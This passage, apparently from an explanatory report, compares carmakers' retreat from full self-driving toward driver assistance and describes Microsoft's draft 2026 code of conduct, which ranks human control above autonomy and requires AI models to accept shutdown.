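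Guardian did not become the product that Toyota had described. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, before the planned minivans with Guardian entered service. By 2025 Toyota had no car on sale under the Guardian name, but it sold simpler interlocks, including one that gently brakes or steers when the driver approaches a hazard, and partial automation for motorways. That April it announced a preliminary agreement with Waymo to work on autonomous technology for private cars.

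Economics may explain much of why companies pursue full autonomy. Toyota's driver-assistance system, Guardian, shared much of its technology with Chauffeur, the company's fully autonomous system. Guardian would therefore have cost almost as much to develop, but every car would still have needed a driver. Ordinary automatic emergency braking costs much less and already prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes. Toyota is only one case, however, and the technical difficulty of sharing control with a driver may have mattered as much as the cost.

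General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company, and moved the work to driver assistance for private cars. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, two years earlier. The prospect of saving labour does not persuade every company, because reaching it takes years of losses. General Motors is still pursuing some autonomy, and in October 2025 it announced a car for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road on highways.

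Microsoft, by contrast, published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft would require a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The following month, The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

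The code would limit agents without ruling them out, and Microsoft continues to sell them. It is too early to judge the code's effect, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The main test will be how often its models stop before completing a task that a competitor's agent would finish, and whether customers accept that.
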